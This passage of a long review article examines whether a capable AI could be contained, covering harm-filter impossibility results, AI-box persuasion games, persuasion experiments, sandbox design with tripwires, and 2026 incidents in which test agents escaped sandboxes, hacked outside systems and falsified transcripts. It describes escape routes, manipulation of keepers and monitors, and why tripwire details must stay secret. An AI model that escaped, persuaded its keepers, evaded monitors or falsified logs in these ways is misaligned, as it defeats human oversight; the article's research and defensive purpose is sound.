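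Programmers already use filters like this to ensure that programs halt. A commenter on *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, an online discussion, points out that in some languages, including Coq, every program that passes the type checker will halt. Coq typically does this by requiring each repetition to work on a smaller piece of the input than the last, so the program must eventually run out of input. It also rejects some programs that would have halted, which programmers then have to rewrite.

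A harm filter could therefore err only by refusing harmless programs, but it might refuse a great many. Alfonseca and colleagues give an argument for this that may matter more than their theorem. They write that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should, works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as train scheduling. A superintelligence helping with epidemics, poverty or climate change would have powerful sensors and take in the state of the world. A filter that approved only what it could prove harmless might approve almost nothing such a system did. This is plausible, but it is a claim about engineering, and AI models can now write formal proofs millions of lines long. Defining harm precisely would be harder than writing the proofs, as with provably safe infrastructure.

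The authors concede that approximate solutions are possible, but say that even in the best case people would have to accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". They compare this to ordinary software. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that sends out someone's missile launch codes, but people open apps every day and this has never happened.

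They doubt that the same practical safety would extend to superintelligence, with good reason, because an error rate is an average. If a filter misjudges one program in a billion, ordinary programmers will hardly ever write that program, but a misaligned AGI that could study the filter might search for it. The search would fail against a filter that blocked every doubtful case, because its only errors would be refusals of safe programs.

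### One program or every program

*design implement and verify*, a post on LessWrong, describes a program meant to add two numbers, a and b. It runs some Turing machine for a steps, then returns a + b − 1 if the machine has halted and a + b if it has not. The program is a correct adder only if the machine never halts, so no procedure can recognise every correct adder. Calculators still work because their designers need only one correct adder and can choose one they can check.

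CSER's reply makes the same distinction. The theorem rules out a test that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, and software engineers have produced many. One of the reply's co-authors added, in the online discussion of Rice's theorem, that the pessimistic reasoning "proves too much", since it would imply that nobody can show anything about any program.

An AGI would be far more complicated than a calculator, and Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard inspection can be with busy beavers, the Turing machines that write the most symbols before halting among all those with the same number of states. The five-state busy beaver runs for 47,176,870 steps. When the paper came out, nobody had proved that about forty other five-state machines would run forever. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the remaining cases in 2024 with a proof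 in Coq. The six-state record holder at the time of the paper wrote more than 10^18267 symbols.

An AGI could be easier to analyze than these tiny programs, despite being far larger. Busy beavers are by definition the most extreme machines of their size, while an engineer can build a large program out of parts that are easy to check. Melo and colleagues recommend that developers start with components that provably have some safety property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Anything built that way would have the property too.

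Even Yampolskiy (2020), who thinks nobody can fully control advanced AI, accepts this limit on the theorem. He writes in *On Controllability of AI* that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says we would be "toast" if we had to control a superintelligent machine that might as well have come from outer space, but points out that people get to design the machine.

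Yampolskiy replies that the first AGI will probably be close to arbitrary. He estimates that about 1% of AI researchers work on safety, since a top AI conference may attract more than 10,000 people and a safety workshop there perhaps 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, he calculates, the first AGI would have at most about a 9% chance of having been designed for safety from the start.

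The calculation treats AGI as equally likely to come from any researcher, adjusted for productivity, which is doubtful when a few companies do most of the leading work. It also changes the meaning of "arbitrary". Rice's theorem is about a test that must handle every program, whereas a carelessly built AGI is one program, and the people containing it may or may not be able to prove things about it. Yampolskiy's worry is still reasonable. Developers train today's AI models instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so, as with Russell's machine from outer space, nobody has chosen the resulting program for being easy to check.

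### Programs that have to stop

Turing's proof requires unlimited time and memory. If a computer stops every program after a million steps, a filter can run HaltHarm in isolation for a million steps and see whether it reaches HarmHumans(). Melo and colleagues therefore propose building AI systems that are certain to halt.

The most common neural networks already halt on every input, since each run is a fixed number of simple operations. If the input is L bits long, the problem is decidable, because a "judge" function could in principle check the output for each of the 2^L possible inputs. But an input of 300 bits, which is fewer than 40 characters of text, would require about 2 × 10^90 checks. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could finish the calculation.

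Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method: judging each output as it appears and replacing any bad one with a harmless default. This works for any model that halts, but it requires a judge that recognises bad outputs, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing one would be the main difficulty in practice.

AI agents bring the halting problem back, because they run a model again and again, possibly without end. A judge designed for single outputs may also miss harm that comes from a series of them. Melo and colleagues would put a counter on the whole process and stop it after a set number of steps. They also describe a way to make the system itself prefer to stop, by giving it the utility function

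U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is the better safeguard, because it works whatever the system wants. Neither method makes the system harmless before it stops, and HarmHumans() always stops. As Melo and colleagues say, a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable without making the system aligned.

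Gumbau Mezquita objects that this restriction helps less than it seems to. One fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but every known method takes exponentially long in the worst cases. And Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can certify a property across all possible finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita thinks AGI needs this universal guarantee because it could rewrite itself into a different system. He also applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting and concludes that no general procedure can determine in advance whether a safe program will still be safe after its next change.

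The objection about time is serious, but the one about rewriting is weaker against a confined system. A program on a computer with fixed memory can reach only a finite number of states, however it rewrites itself. It would need more hardware to go beyond them, and a sandbox is supposed to keep it from getting any. The operators could also pause the program after each change and check the new version before letting it continue. Gumbau Mezquita lists this among the available trade-offs, with delay as the drawback.

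### Isolation without prediction

A sandbox, unlike a harm filter, does not have to predict what a program would do in the world. If the computer has no connection to the dam, HarmHumans() cannot open the floodgates, and the keepers needn't know whether T halts. The proof itself relies on isolation. HaltHarm first runs T, and Alfonseca and colleagues treat this step as harmless only because they assume that an isolated program cannot hurt anyone. If isolation never worked, T might do harm before it finished, and knowing whether HaltHarm does harm would no longer be enough to tell whether T halts. The theorem does not show whether anyone can isolate a real computer that well, which depends on hardware and software.

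*Superintelligence cannot be contained* addressed different questions in its 2016 and 2021 versions. The first version assumed a perfectly reliable set of control strategies and asked whether people could then "guarantee successful containment". The 2021 version assumed from the outset that people could contain the system perfectly, and asked whether experts who tested it in confinement could verify that it was harmless. The title stayed the same, even though the second question, which the theorem suits well, is about when to let a system out.

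Other writers have drawn similar conclusions from different results in logic. Haider calls the containment problem "fundamentally unsolvable" in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, but defines success as complete control, which includes fully predicting what the AI will do. Haider still recommends imperfect containment with a small error rate.

One of Haider's arguments uses Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. To build a more powerful successor, it would have to trust the successor's proofs, but it cannot prove that they are trustworthy. This is an obstacle for an AI that has to verify its own successors, but human keepers can cut a system's cables without proving that its reasoning is sound.

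In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues use Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But something unpredictable can still have limits, just as the roll of a die is unpredictable but always between one and six.

### No universal certificate

The theorem rules out a test that a regulator or an AI company might want, one that correctly reports for every AI system whether it is safe to release. Making the tester more intelligent would not help, because Turing's argument applies to every procedure, including a superintelligent one. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore warn against expecting one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk.

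Anyone who wants to certify an AGI therefore needs an argument about that particular system, and *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* concludes that the burden of proof shifts to AI researchers. Simple programs such as calculators can be reliable, but it would be a mistake to assume that a complex program is predictable before somebody has shown that it is. If an AGI's developers cannot show this, they can keep it confined, and the decision to let it out then depends on the judgement of the people who talk to it.

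## Persuading the people who guard the system

A common argument against sandboxes is that a confined AGI will convince its keepers to release it if it is good enough at persuasion. The reasoning is that its keepers have the power to do so, they must read what it writes for it to be useful, and words can change people's minds.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow from them. People change their minds about many things, but that doesn't mean the right words could get anyone to do anything. The argument needs the stronger premise that some message would persuade the particular keeper on duty to release the system, and that the system could find it. If no such message exists, extra intelligence won't help. The argument also assumes that the keepers have the power to release the system, but their employer can decide not to give that power to anyone on duty.

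This danger differs from the one in the Alice example, where the keeper unknowingly acts for the system without deciding to free it. Limits on output help against both.

### A prisoner who thinks faster

Vinge's thought experiment shows how much extra time a faster-thinking system would have to outwit its guards. He asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to escape over a period of years, as the prisoner experiences them. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters. If a master spent 30 seconds typing a question, the prisoner would have almost a year to plan.

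At this speed, the prisoner could write and discard thousands of drafts of every message. But the speed would not give it more information about its masters, who would still respond at their own pace. In an hour of conversation at one message a minute, the prisoner would get sixty chances to see how a master reacts, and would experience nearly two years of waiting between them. To choose among its drafts, it would have to predict which would work, and extra time helps with that only if the prisoner already understands people fairly well.

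Vinge recognized the limits of speed. He called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind run at high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. He thought the more important kind of superintelligence would be better in some way that is hard to describe. His prisoner is human and starts with a human understanding of jailers, whereas a fast AGI with a poor grasp of people might produce only polished arguments that are still bad. Vinge also doesn't specify whether his prisoner picks the lock or talks a master into opening the door, so the example isn't really evidence about persuasion in particular.

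### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky tried to test directly whether an AI could persuade a person to release it. People kept telling him that they could refuse, whatever it said, so in 2002 he began offering to play the AI in a private text chat while a doubter played the gatekeeper. If he was still in the box at the end, he would pay the doubter. Nathan Russell, who played in March for $10, and David McFadzean, who played in July for $20, both let him out.

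The players in those two games agreed only to secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set of rules, which he says he had already followed voluntarily. The AI player may lie, but may not offer the gatekeeper anything of value in the real world. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and can drop out of character. To win, the AI player must get the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Accepting the blueprint of a dangerous machine doesn't count, so the game leaves out Alice's problem. Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both consent.

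In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games he played after people started to offer him stakes in the thousands of dollars. These opponents seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced that even a superhuman AI would fail, but he was tempted by the money. He won the first game, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he was losing. This brought his record as the AI to three wins and two losses.

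Other people tried the game, with mixed results. A LessWrong member called Tuxedage played the AI four times in 2013 and won once. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that win and another as gatekeeper, and advises that gatekeepers should win by default. In the next two games, each gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 in total after losing. According to *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, one gatekeeper, Alexei, put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2%, and the other, who stayed anonymous, put it below 1%, while Tuxedage estimated 90% and 85%. Both gatekeepers won, but both said they had come close to losing, and Alexei had negotiated a rule change in his favour beforehand.

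*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game in which the gatekeeper, datawitch, started out completely confident but gave in to a housemate called Ra after more than two hours. No money was at stake.

### What a win proves

The games are a poor guide to how often a real AI would succeed. Even if Yudkowsky's five games were a random sample, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But he chose his first opponents for their stated confidence and his later ones partly for their ability to pay. The players mostly come from a community that worries about AI, and some gatekeepers may have been happy to lose if it made other people worry too. Unreported games are another problem. A commenter on datawitch's post suspected that gatekeepers don't bother to write up games they "predictably" win, and had won one without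 reporting it.

The incentives were also weak. A gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky lost $10 and some pride, and knew the other player was not a superintelligence. His two defeats came after the stakes rose, but he also won a game at high stakes, and three games are too few to show a pattern. Another commenter offered to play gatekeeper and stake $10,000 against the other player's $1,000, or up to ten times as much at the same odds. Anyone with a 10% chance of getting out would profit on average from that bet, but the commenter predicted nobody would take it.

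Keepers of a real AGI would have more to fear from releasing it than any player in the game did, which would make them more careful, but they might also have more to gain. In the game, the AI player can announce a cure for cancer that works under the rules, but no actual patient gets better. A real AGI might have a cure that would help real patients.

Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. Yudkowsky wanted it so that nobody could read a transcript and say they would not have fallen for that. His concern was reasonable. When *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) broke with custom by giving an account of a game, one reader replied that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did, though they found the account convincing overall. But without a transcript, nobody can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in too easily, or gave in to something that would only work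 in a game. Outsiders have read the logs of a few games and vouched that the players kept to the rules, which addresses cheating but not these other doubts.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the games were a response to an absolute claim. His early opponents said they could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say that would make them give in. One win against such a person refutes the claim for that person and gives everyone else a reason to distrust the same certainty. Alexei came to distrust his own certainty even though he won. He had been sure of winning because he couldn't think of an argument that would persuade him, and he came to see this as a terrible way to estimate the chance that someone else could think of one.

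This reply succeeds, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that most well-chosen guards would refuse most of the time. Yudkowsky himself describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". *The AGI Containment Problem* draws from them the lesson that past some level of intelligence, an untrusted AGI shouldn't have two-way conversations with anyone, and past a higher level, people should handle even its log files with great care. These precautions are reasonable, but games between two humans can't show where either level lies.

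Still, even a modest success rate would be a problem if the system got many attempts. If it had a 1% chance of persuading each new keeper, and the chances were independent, it would have a 63% chance of persuading at least one out of a hundred.

### Measuring AI persuasion

Researchers have since measured how well AI models persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either an AI model or a human persuader, and nobody told them which. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

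The AI models beat every group on the human side, which included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The human side also included professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

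| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

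Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Speed therefore helped the AI, though Vinge's prisoner used it to think rather than to write more. Keepers could remove much of this advantage by limiting how much a system writes and how fast. They would still face something about as persuasive as a well-coached debating champion, and a superintelligence might have other advantages that these limits wouldn't remove.

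The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later, and a follow-up on donations found no lasting effect. This is reassuring about elections but less so about gatekeepers, since releasing the system might take only a few minutes.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary conditions. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had American voters use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had one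 openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from chance, although a more sensitive set of three questions showed a small effect. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. People whose habits gave the chatbot over twice as many opportunities to bring it up were no more persuaded. Users were slightly more likely to notice that the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

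A gatekeeper who discusses release with a confined AGI is in a situation closer to the open conversation than to the covert one, so the larger figure is more relevant. But gatekeepers have some control over which situation they are in. They can keep conversations to the task and end any that turn to release, which would leave the system looking for openings, as the covert chatbot did. The comparison is limited because Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained, and a system that wanted to get out might risk being more forceful.

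### From an opinion to a broken rule

Neither study involved anything like opening a sandbox. People risk nothing by changing their rating of a government policy, and the donors were giving away at most a pound that the researchers had just given them. A guard would have to break an explicit rule, perhaps lose a job, and risk the disaster they were trained to prevent. An average shift can also sound more dramatic than it is, since someone who moves from 20 to 34 on a 100-point scale is still opposed. The AI models converted 48% of the people who started out opposed to a policy, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans, but persuading someone to support a policy is still much easier than persuading a guard to do something they could be fired for.

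The experiment in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because its 120 participants had to make decisions, one of which was about access. Each participant worked through four tasks with an AI assistant, which had a hidden goal in two of them. In one task, a coding assistant that was supposed to help set up a website tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory. Across all the tasks, the assistants achieved their hidden goals 65.4% of the time. A trained guard should do better, because nobody had told these participants that the assistant might be hostile or given them a rule to enforce.

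In *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), language models played both a prisoner and a guard. The prisoner's goal was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. Two of the five models mixed up their roles so often that the researchers analysed only the other three. Depending on the model, the prisoner got the extra hour in 23% to 65% of cases but escaped in only about 3% to 7%. The low escape rate isn't very reassuring, because prisoners who were supposed to escape often never tried to persuade the guard. The models were also weak by current standards, and a model playing a guard may be easier or harder to persuade than a person. The gap between the two success rates is still suggestive, because a confined AGI might start by asking for something small.

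There is also a real case of an AI changing the mind of someone whose job was to examine it. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts how Google asked the engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. While talking with it, Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, and he went public in 2022. Nobody had given LaMDA the goal of persuading him. One engineer out of many is weak evidence about people in general, but the case suggests that a company can't rely on every examiner staying detached. Lemoine's belief did not free LaMDA, though, and a well-run organisation would try to prevent any one person's belief from being enough to free a system.

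### More than one keeper

Yudkowsky's rules give a gatekeeper sole authority over release, which a careful organisation would avoid. He suggested variants with a committee but left them for others to try, so his games provide no evidence about how well a committee would resist persuasion.

Adding keepers can raise or lower the chance of escape, depending on whether one keeper can release the system alone. Suppose the system has an independent 10% chance of persuading each keeper. If any one of ten keepers can release it, its chance of getting out is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If three keepers must all agree, its chance is 0.1^3, or 0.1%.

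The second figure is too optimistic, because the keepers' decisions would not be independent. They would have similar training, read similar messages and talk to each other, and the first one to change sides could try to persuade the rest. If there is a 5% chance that the system finds an argument that convinces every keeper, the risk cannot fall below 5%, however many signatures the rules require. One partial remedy is to require approval from people who never communicate with the system and see only evidence gathered in other ways. They would be harder for the system to influence, but they would know less about it.

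An organisation can also restrict conversation by allowing keepers to ask only questions that colleagues have approved in advance, and by limiting the length of the replies. A second AI could monitor the conversation. In the study by Wachowiak and colleagues, a "warden" model privately warned users when it suspected manipulation, which cut the success rate of the assistants' hidden goals from 65.4% to 30.4%. The warden was weaker than the model it was watching, which offers some hope that a less capable model could help guard an AGI. But false alarms made users less likely to take good advice from honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. An AGI might also try to manipulate the warden, since the warden has to read what the AGI writes.

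Workplace rules don't control what an AI's guards think about it off duty. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) considers an AI that arrives in a message from extraterrestrials and runs on an isolated computer on the Moon. It points out that even under military discipline, the people examining the AI would go home with their own feelings about it, and might wonder whether it is ethical to imprison something that expresses great pain. If the AI promised a cure for cancer or a message of salvation, a cult could form around it. People who had never communicated with the AI might then press for its release.

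Another commenter on datawitch's post drew a comparison with prisons. Inmates talk to guards every day, and few talk their way out. This is decent evidence that institutions can withstand human persuaders, although prisons also have walls, and no inmate is superintelligent. Guards who would never unlock the gate may still carry a message or bring in a phone. For a confined AGI, a favour like that would already count as an escape. Requiring three people to approve a release does not prevent such favours, so the organisation would also have to ensure that no single sympathetic keeper could smuggle out a file or plug in a cable.

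A committee also doesn't help much if its members want to approve the system's release. Unlike a prison, a company has a commercial reason to release what it contains, because it builds an AGI in order to use it. The gatekeepers may be the employees who review a model's behaviour and decide whether it is ready for customers. A misaligned system would only have to convince them that it had met the company's conditions for release, without persuading anyone to break a rule.

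## Whether computing infrastructure can hold a capable system

A company that decides not to release an AGI still has to run it on a computer, and the decision means little if the AGI can escape from that computer. The company can disconnect the computer from everything outside, or leave it on a network and use software to limit what the AGI can reach. Engineers understand physical disconnection much better than software limits.

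### Walls and software

A computer with no cable or radio link to a network cannot send anything over one, however intelligent the program it runs. Engineers call this separation an air gap, and an inspector can look for cables without understanding the program. Some unusual channels remain, such as radio interference from the circuits, though the military has shielding against that. People are the more common weakness. The Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap to reach the control systems of an Iranian nuclear plant, probably because someone plugged in an infected USB stick. *The AGI Containment Problem* adds that developers may connect systems across the gap themselves to get around a technical problem.

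When a software sandbox runs on a connected computer, only code separates the AGI from the network. This code typically includes an operating system, drivers for the chips and perhaps a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. Together they can come to millions of lines, and one exploitable fault in the wrong place may be enough to let the AGI out. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of security flaws for the common sandboxing and virtual machine products. Every major product they checked had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years, and new flaws were turning up fast enough to suggest that many more remained. They thought people could probably fix all the flaws that people can find, but saw no reason to expect the products to hold a system smarter than any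 person.

Instead of fixing flaws one at a time, engineers can prove mathematically that a system is free of several kinds of fault. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) points to small systems such as seL4, an operating-system core that has such a proof. But a proof about software assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers intended. Researchers have used a script in a web browser to corrupt a computer's memory by exploiting an electrical weakness in the memory chips, and no proof about the software alone would have ruled that out.

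In their paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom prefer simple, inert barriers to clever ones. A clever barrier, such as a program that monitors the oracle and decides when to cut it off, has to take in information about the oracle, so the oracle can try to deceive it or take it over. A concrete wall takes in no information and makes no decisions. Its builders can also understand it completely, which matters if the oracle may be more intelligent than they are. But a wall cannot detect when something has gone wrong. Mickens and colleagues therefore combine monitoring with physical fail-safes, from mechanically disconnecting the network cables to flooding the data centre.

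### What a container has to do

An air gap is not enough for testing, the use Babcock and colleagues mainly had in mind. A system that never left its machine could still falsify its test results, disable the monitoring, or hide a copy of itself in the firmware and wait for the next test. If the developers believed the false results, they might release the system themselves.

*The AGI Containment Problem* accordingly sets six requirements for a container:

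1. It blocks unintended channels in both directions, including files left on a disk by earlier tests.
2. It protects the logs, so that programmers see what the AGI really computed and not what the AGI wants to show them.
3. It supports tripwires, which are checks that shut the AGI down if it seems to be misbehaving. The AGI must not be able to remove them or study them in detail.
4. It makes each run repeatable, so that researchers can reproduce anything suspicious.
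5. It lets researchers return the hardware to a clean state after a test.
6. It stops separate tests from communicating with each other.

No software available in 2016 met all six. The paper proposed combining existing tools in layers, so that a fault in one would not open the whole container.

It illustrates the danger with an AGI that has no hostility to anyone and aims only for a high score in Super Mario. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code, which could set the score to the largest number that fits in its four bytes, 2^31 − 1, or about 2.1 billion. If the software that reports the score to the AGI can handle larger numbers, the AGI has a reason to look for a bug in the program that simulates the game console. Exploiting that bug would let it run code on a real server. It would then have broken out of two restricted environments and received a much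 higher score each time.

Layers also give the tripwires more chances to catch an escape. Suppose each attempt to break something has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, and getting through every layer takes twenty attempts. If the chances are independent, the AGI gets out unnoticed with probability 0.8^20, or about 1%. Its odds are much better if it can work out which attempts won't set off an alarm, so the details of the tripwires have to stay secret. The alarms also only help if someone responds to them.

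### Whether developers would use one

Strict containment is expensive. Babcock and colleagues define light containment as simple and convenient, like a firewall or an ordinary virtual machine. Medium containment adds modest costs, such as those of specialised hardware or constant outside supervision. Heavy containment is meant to hold even a superintelligence, for example by allowing only a few yes/no answers or putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible, but it severely limits what the developers can do with the system.

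*The AGI Containment Problem* concedes that the measures earlier writers had proposed "seem too burdensome to be implemented by competitive AGI projects". A developer who used heavy containment in a race would fall behind, though Babcock and colleagues thought responsible teams might well accept medium containment. But nobody expects the measures that developers would tolerate to hold a superintelligence. This matters less if containment is temporary, and Babcock and colleagues saw it only as a way to test systems until developers could make them safe by other means.

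Yudkowsky and Soares reject the third premise of the containment argument, that developers try to confine the system at all. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they answer, "They won't." An AI that can read a customer's email and browse the web is more profitable than one that can't, so companies connect their systems to as much as possible. Like Vinge, they expect any company that holds back to lose out to its competitors. They add that even during training, when the AI itself has no internet access, it runs on computers that do.

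They are largely right about products. Customers pay for AI agents because the agents can act, and a sandbox that prevented them from acting would remove most of their value. The claim is less accurate about testing, because both OpenAI and Anthropic run tests in sandboxes. The third premise may therefore be true of a system for a few weeks or months, until its release. Whether that short confinement helps depends on whether the sandbox holds and whether the tests reveal anything the developers would act on.

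### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal hacking tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked than to steal answers. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use, and it suspended live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During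 Internal Tests* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from another organisation to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine and left much of the reading to AI agents. They describe these agents as often unreliable, so the totals are estimates.

The July incident violated at least three of the 2016 requirements. Separate tests communicated with each other, OpenAI was not running the monitors that could have raised an alarm, and the logs were not fully protected. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

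### Misconfigured tests or failing sandboxes

One reading of these incidents is that the developers set up their tests badly. On many other runs, OpenAI used monitors that read its models' reasoning, and it estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it builds into its products. When it later repeated the hacking test, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. One team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening.

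This reading fits Anthropic's earlier incidents even better. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained access to real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner built the tests in all four cases, and that none happened because a model decided to break out. Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned but narrow in scope, since the models kept to the exercises they had been given.

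Anthropic then checked its other recent tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that no model had broken through the boundary of the company's own sandbox, although models had used various configuration mistakes. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that gets out through a configuration mistake has not tested whether the boundary itself would hold.

The incidents can also be read as early evidence that sandboxes fail against capable systems, and the OpenAI case supports this reading. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got past it by finding previously unknown software flaws. After the security team made repairs in early July, agents were back on the internet within days. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot that might also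 be the last.

Both readings are partly right. Setting up a sandbox correctly is part of containment, so a developer who often gets it wrong cannot contain much, but developers can correct these mistakes. Unknown flaws are harder to deal with, because nobody can be sure of having found them all. The July incident shows that models available in 2026, whether or not they count as AGI, can defeat a sandbox that its developer had tested and considered adequate. It does not show that they could have done so with the monitors running, or from a computer with no connection to break through. Anthropic's October disclosure is evidence about a different problem, because a model that already has web access can have effects that nobody authorised without escaping from a sandbox.

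### Keeping a model inside the company

A company worried about a model can also restrict it to its own staff, but the model can still escape. OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most to drive the July attack, in which the agents reached Hugging Face and also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Axios reported that the Anthropic models that gained access to real systems included an internal research model.

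Keeping a model internal protects customers and limits the number of people who can misuse it or be persuaded by it. But staff want a powerful model for their hardest work, which at an AI company includes writing the company's software. That job would put a misaligned AGI in one of the most sensitive places it could be, where it could tamper with the code meant to contain it or with the next model.

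### A more careful sandbox

The 2026 incidents all involved computers with some connection to the outside, so they provide little evidence about an air-gapped laboratory. Researchers could run many tests in one. For a hacking test, they can copy in the necessary software beforehand, along with imitation targets for the AGI to attack. They would still need a cluster, since Babcock and colleagues expected an AGI to run on many linked computers, but the cluster need not connect to anything else. The tests would be less realistic, and an AGI might behave well only because it recognised the laboratory.

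Work that needs current information or outside customers is harder to do this way, so operators would have to rely on software isolation and on noticing trouble quickly. Since July, OpenAI has required that the reasoning of its more capable models be monitored whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. If the most severe kind of alarm goes off, responders have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. That is fast for a human organisation, but it may be too slow to stop a system that can escape in a few minutes.

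OpenAI is also investing in using its own models to attack its sandboxes continuously, to find the flaws first. The defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the source code and keep searching before they put anything dangerous inside. But the best model for finding flaws may be the one they are trying to contain, or a closely related one, and a misaligned model could withhold the best flaw it finds. Using several unrelated models would help unless only the most capable one could find the flaw.

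Proper care would therefore prevent most of the kinds of failure seen in 2026. An air-gapped cluster with working tripwires and staff who respond to them has a decent chance of holding an AGI of roughly human ability during a few months of tests. Nobody has comparable experience with containing a superintelligence.

### Hardening the outside world

Another proposal is to strengthen whatever an escaped system might attack. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American policy research organisation, argue that this could work even against superintelligence. They start from limits that no amount of intelligence removes, such as the laws of physics and the mathematics of information. They hope to make every attack require more time, computing power or energy, and to raise the chance that people will notice it, though they do not expect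 a perfect defence.

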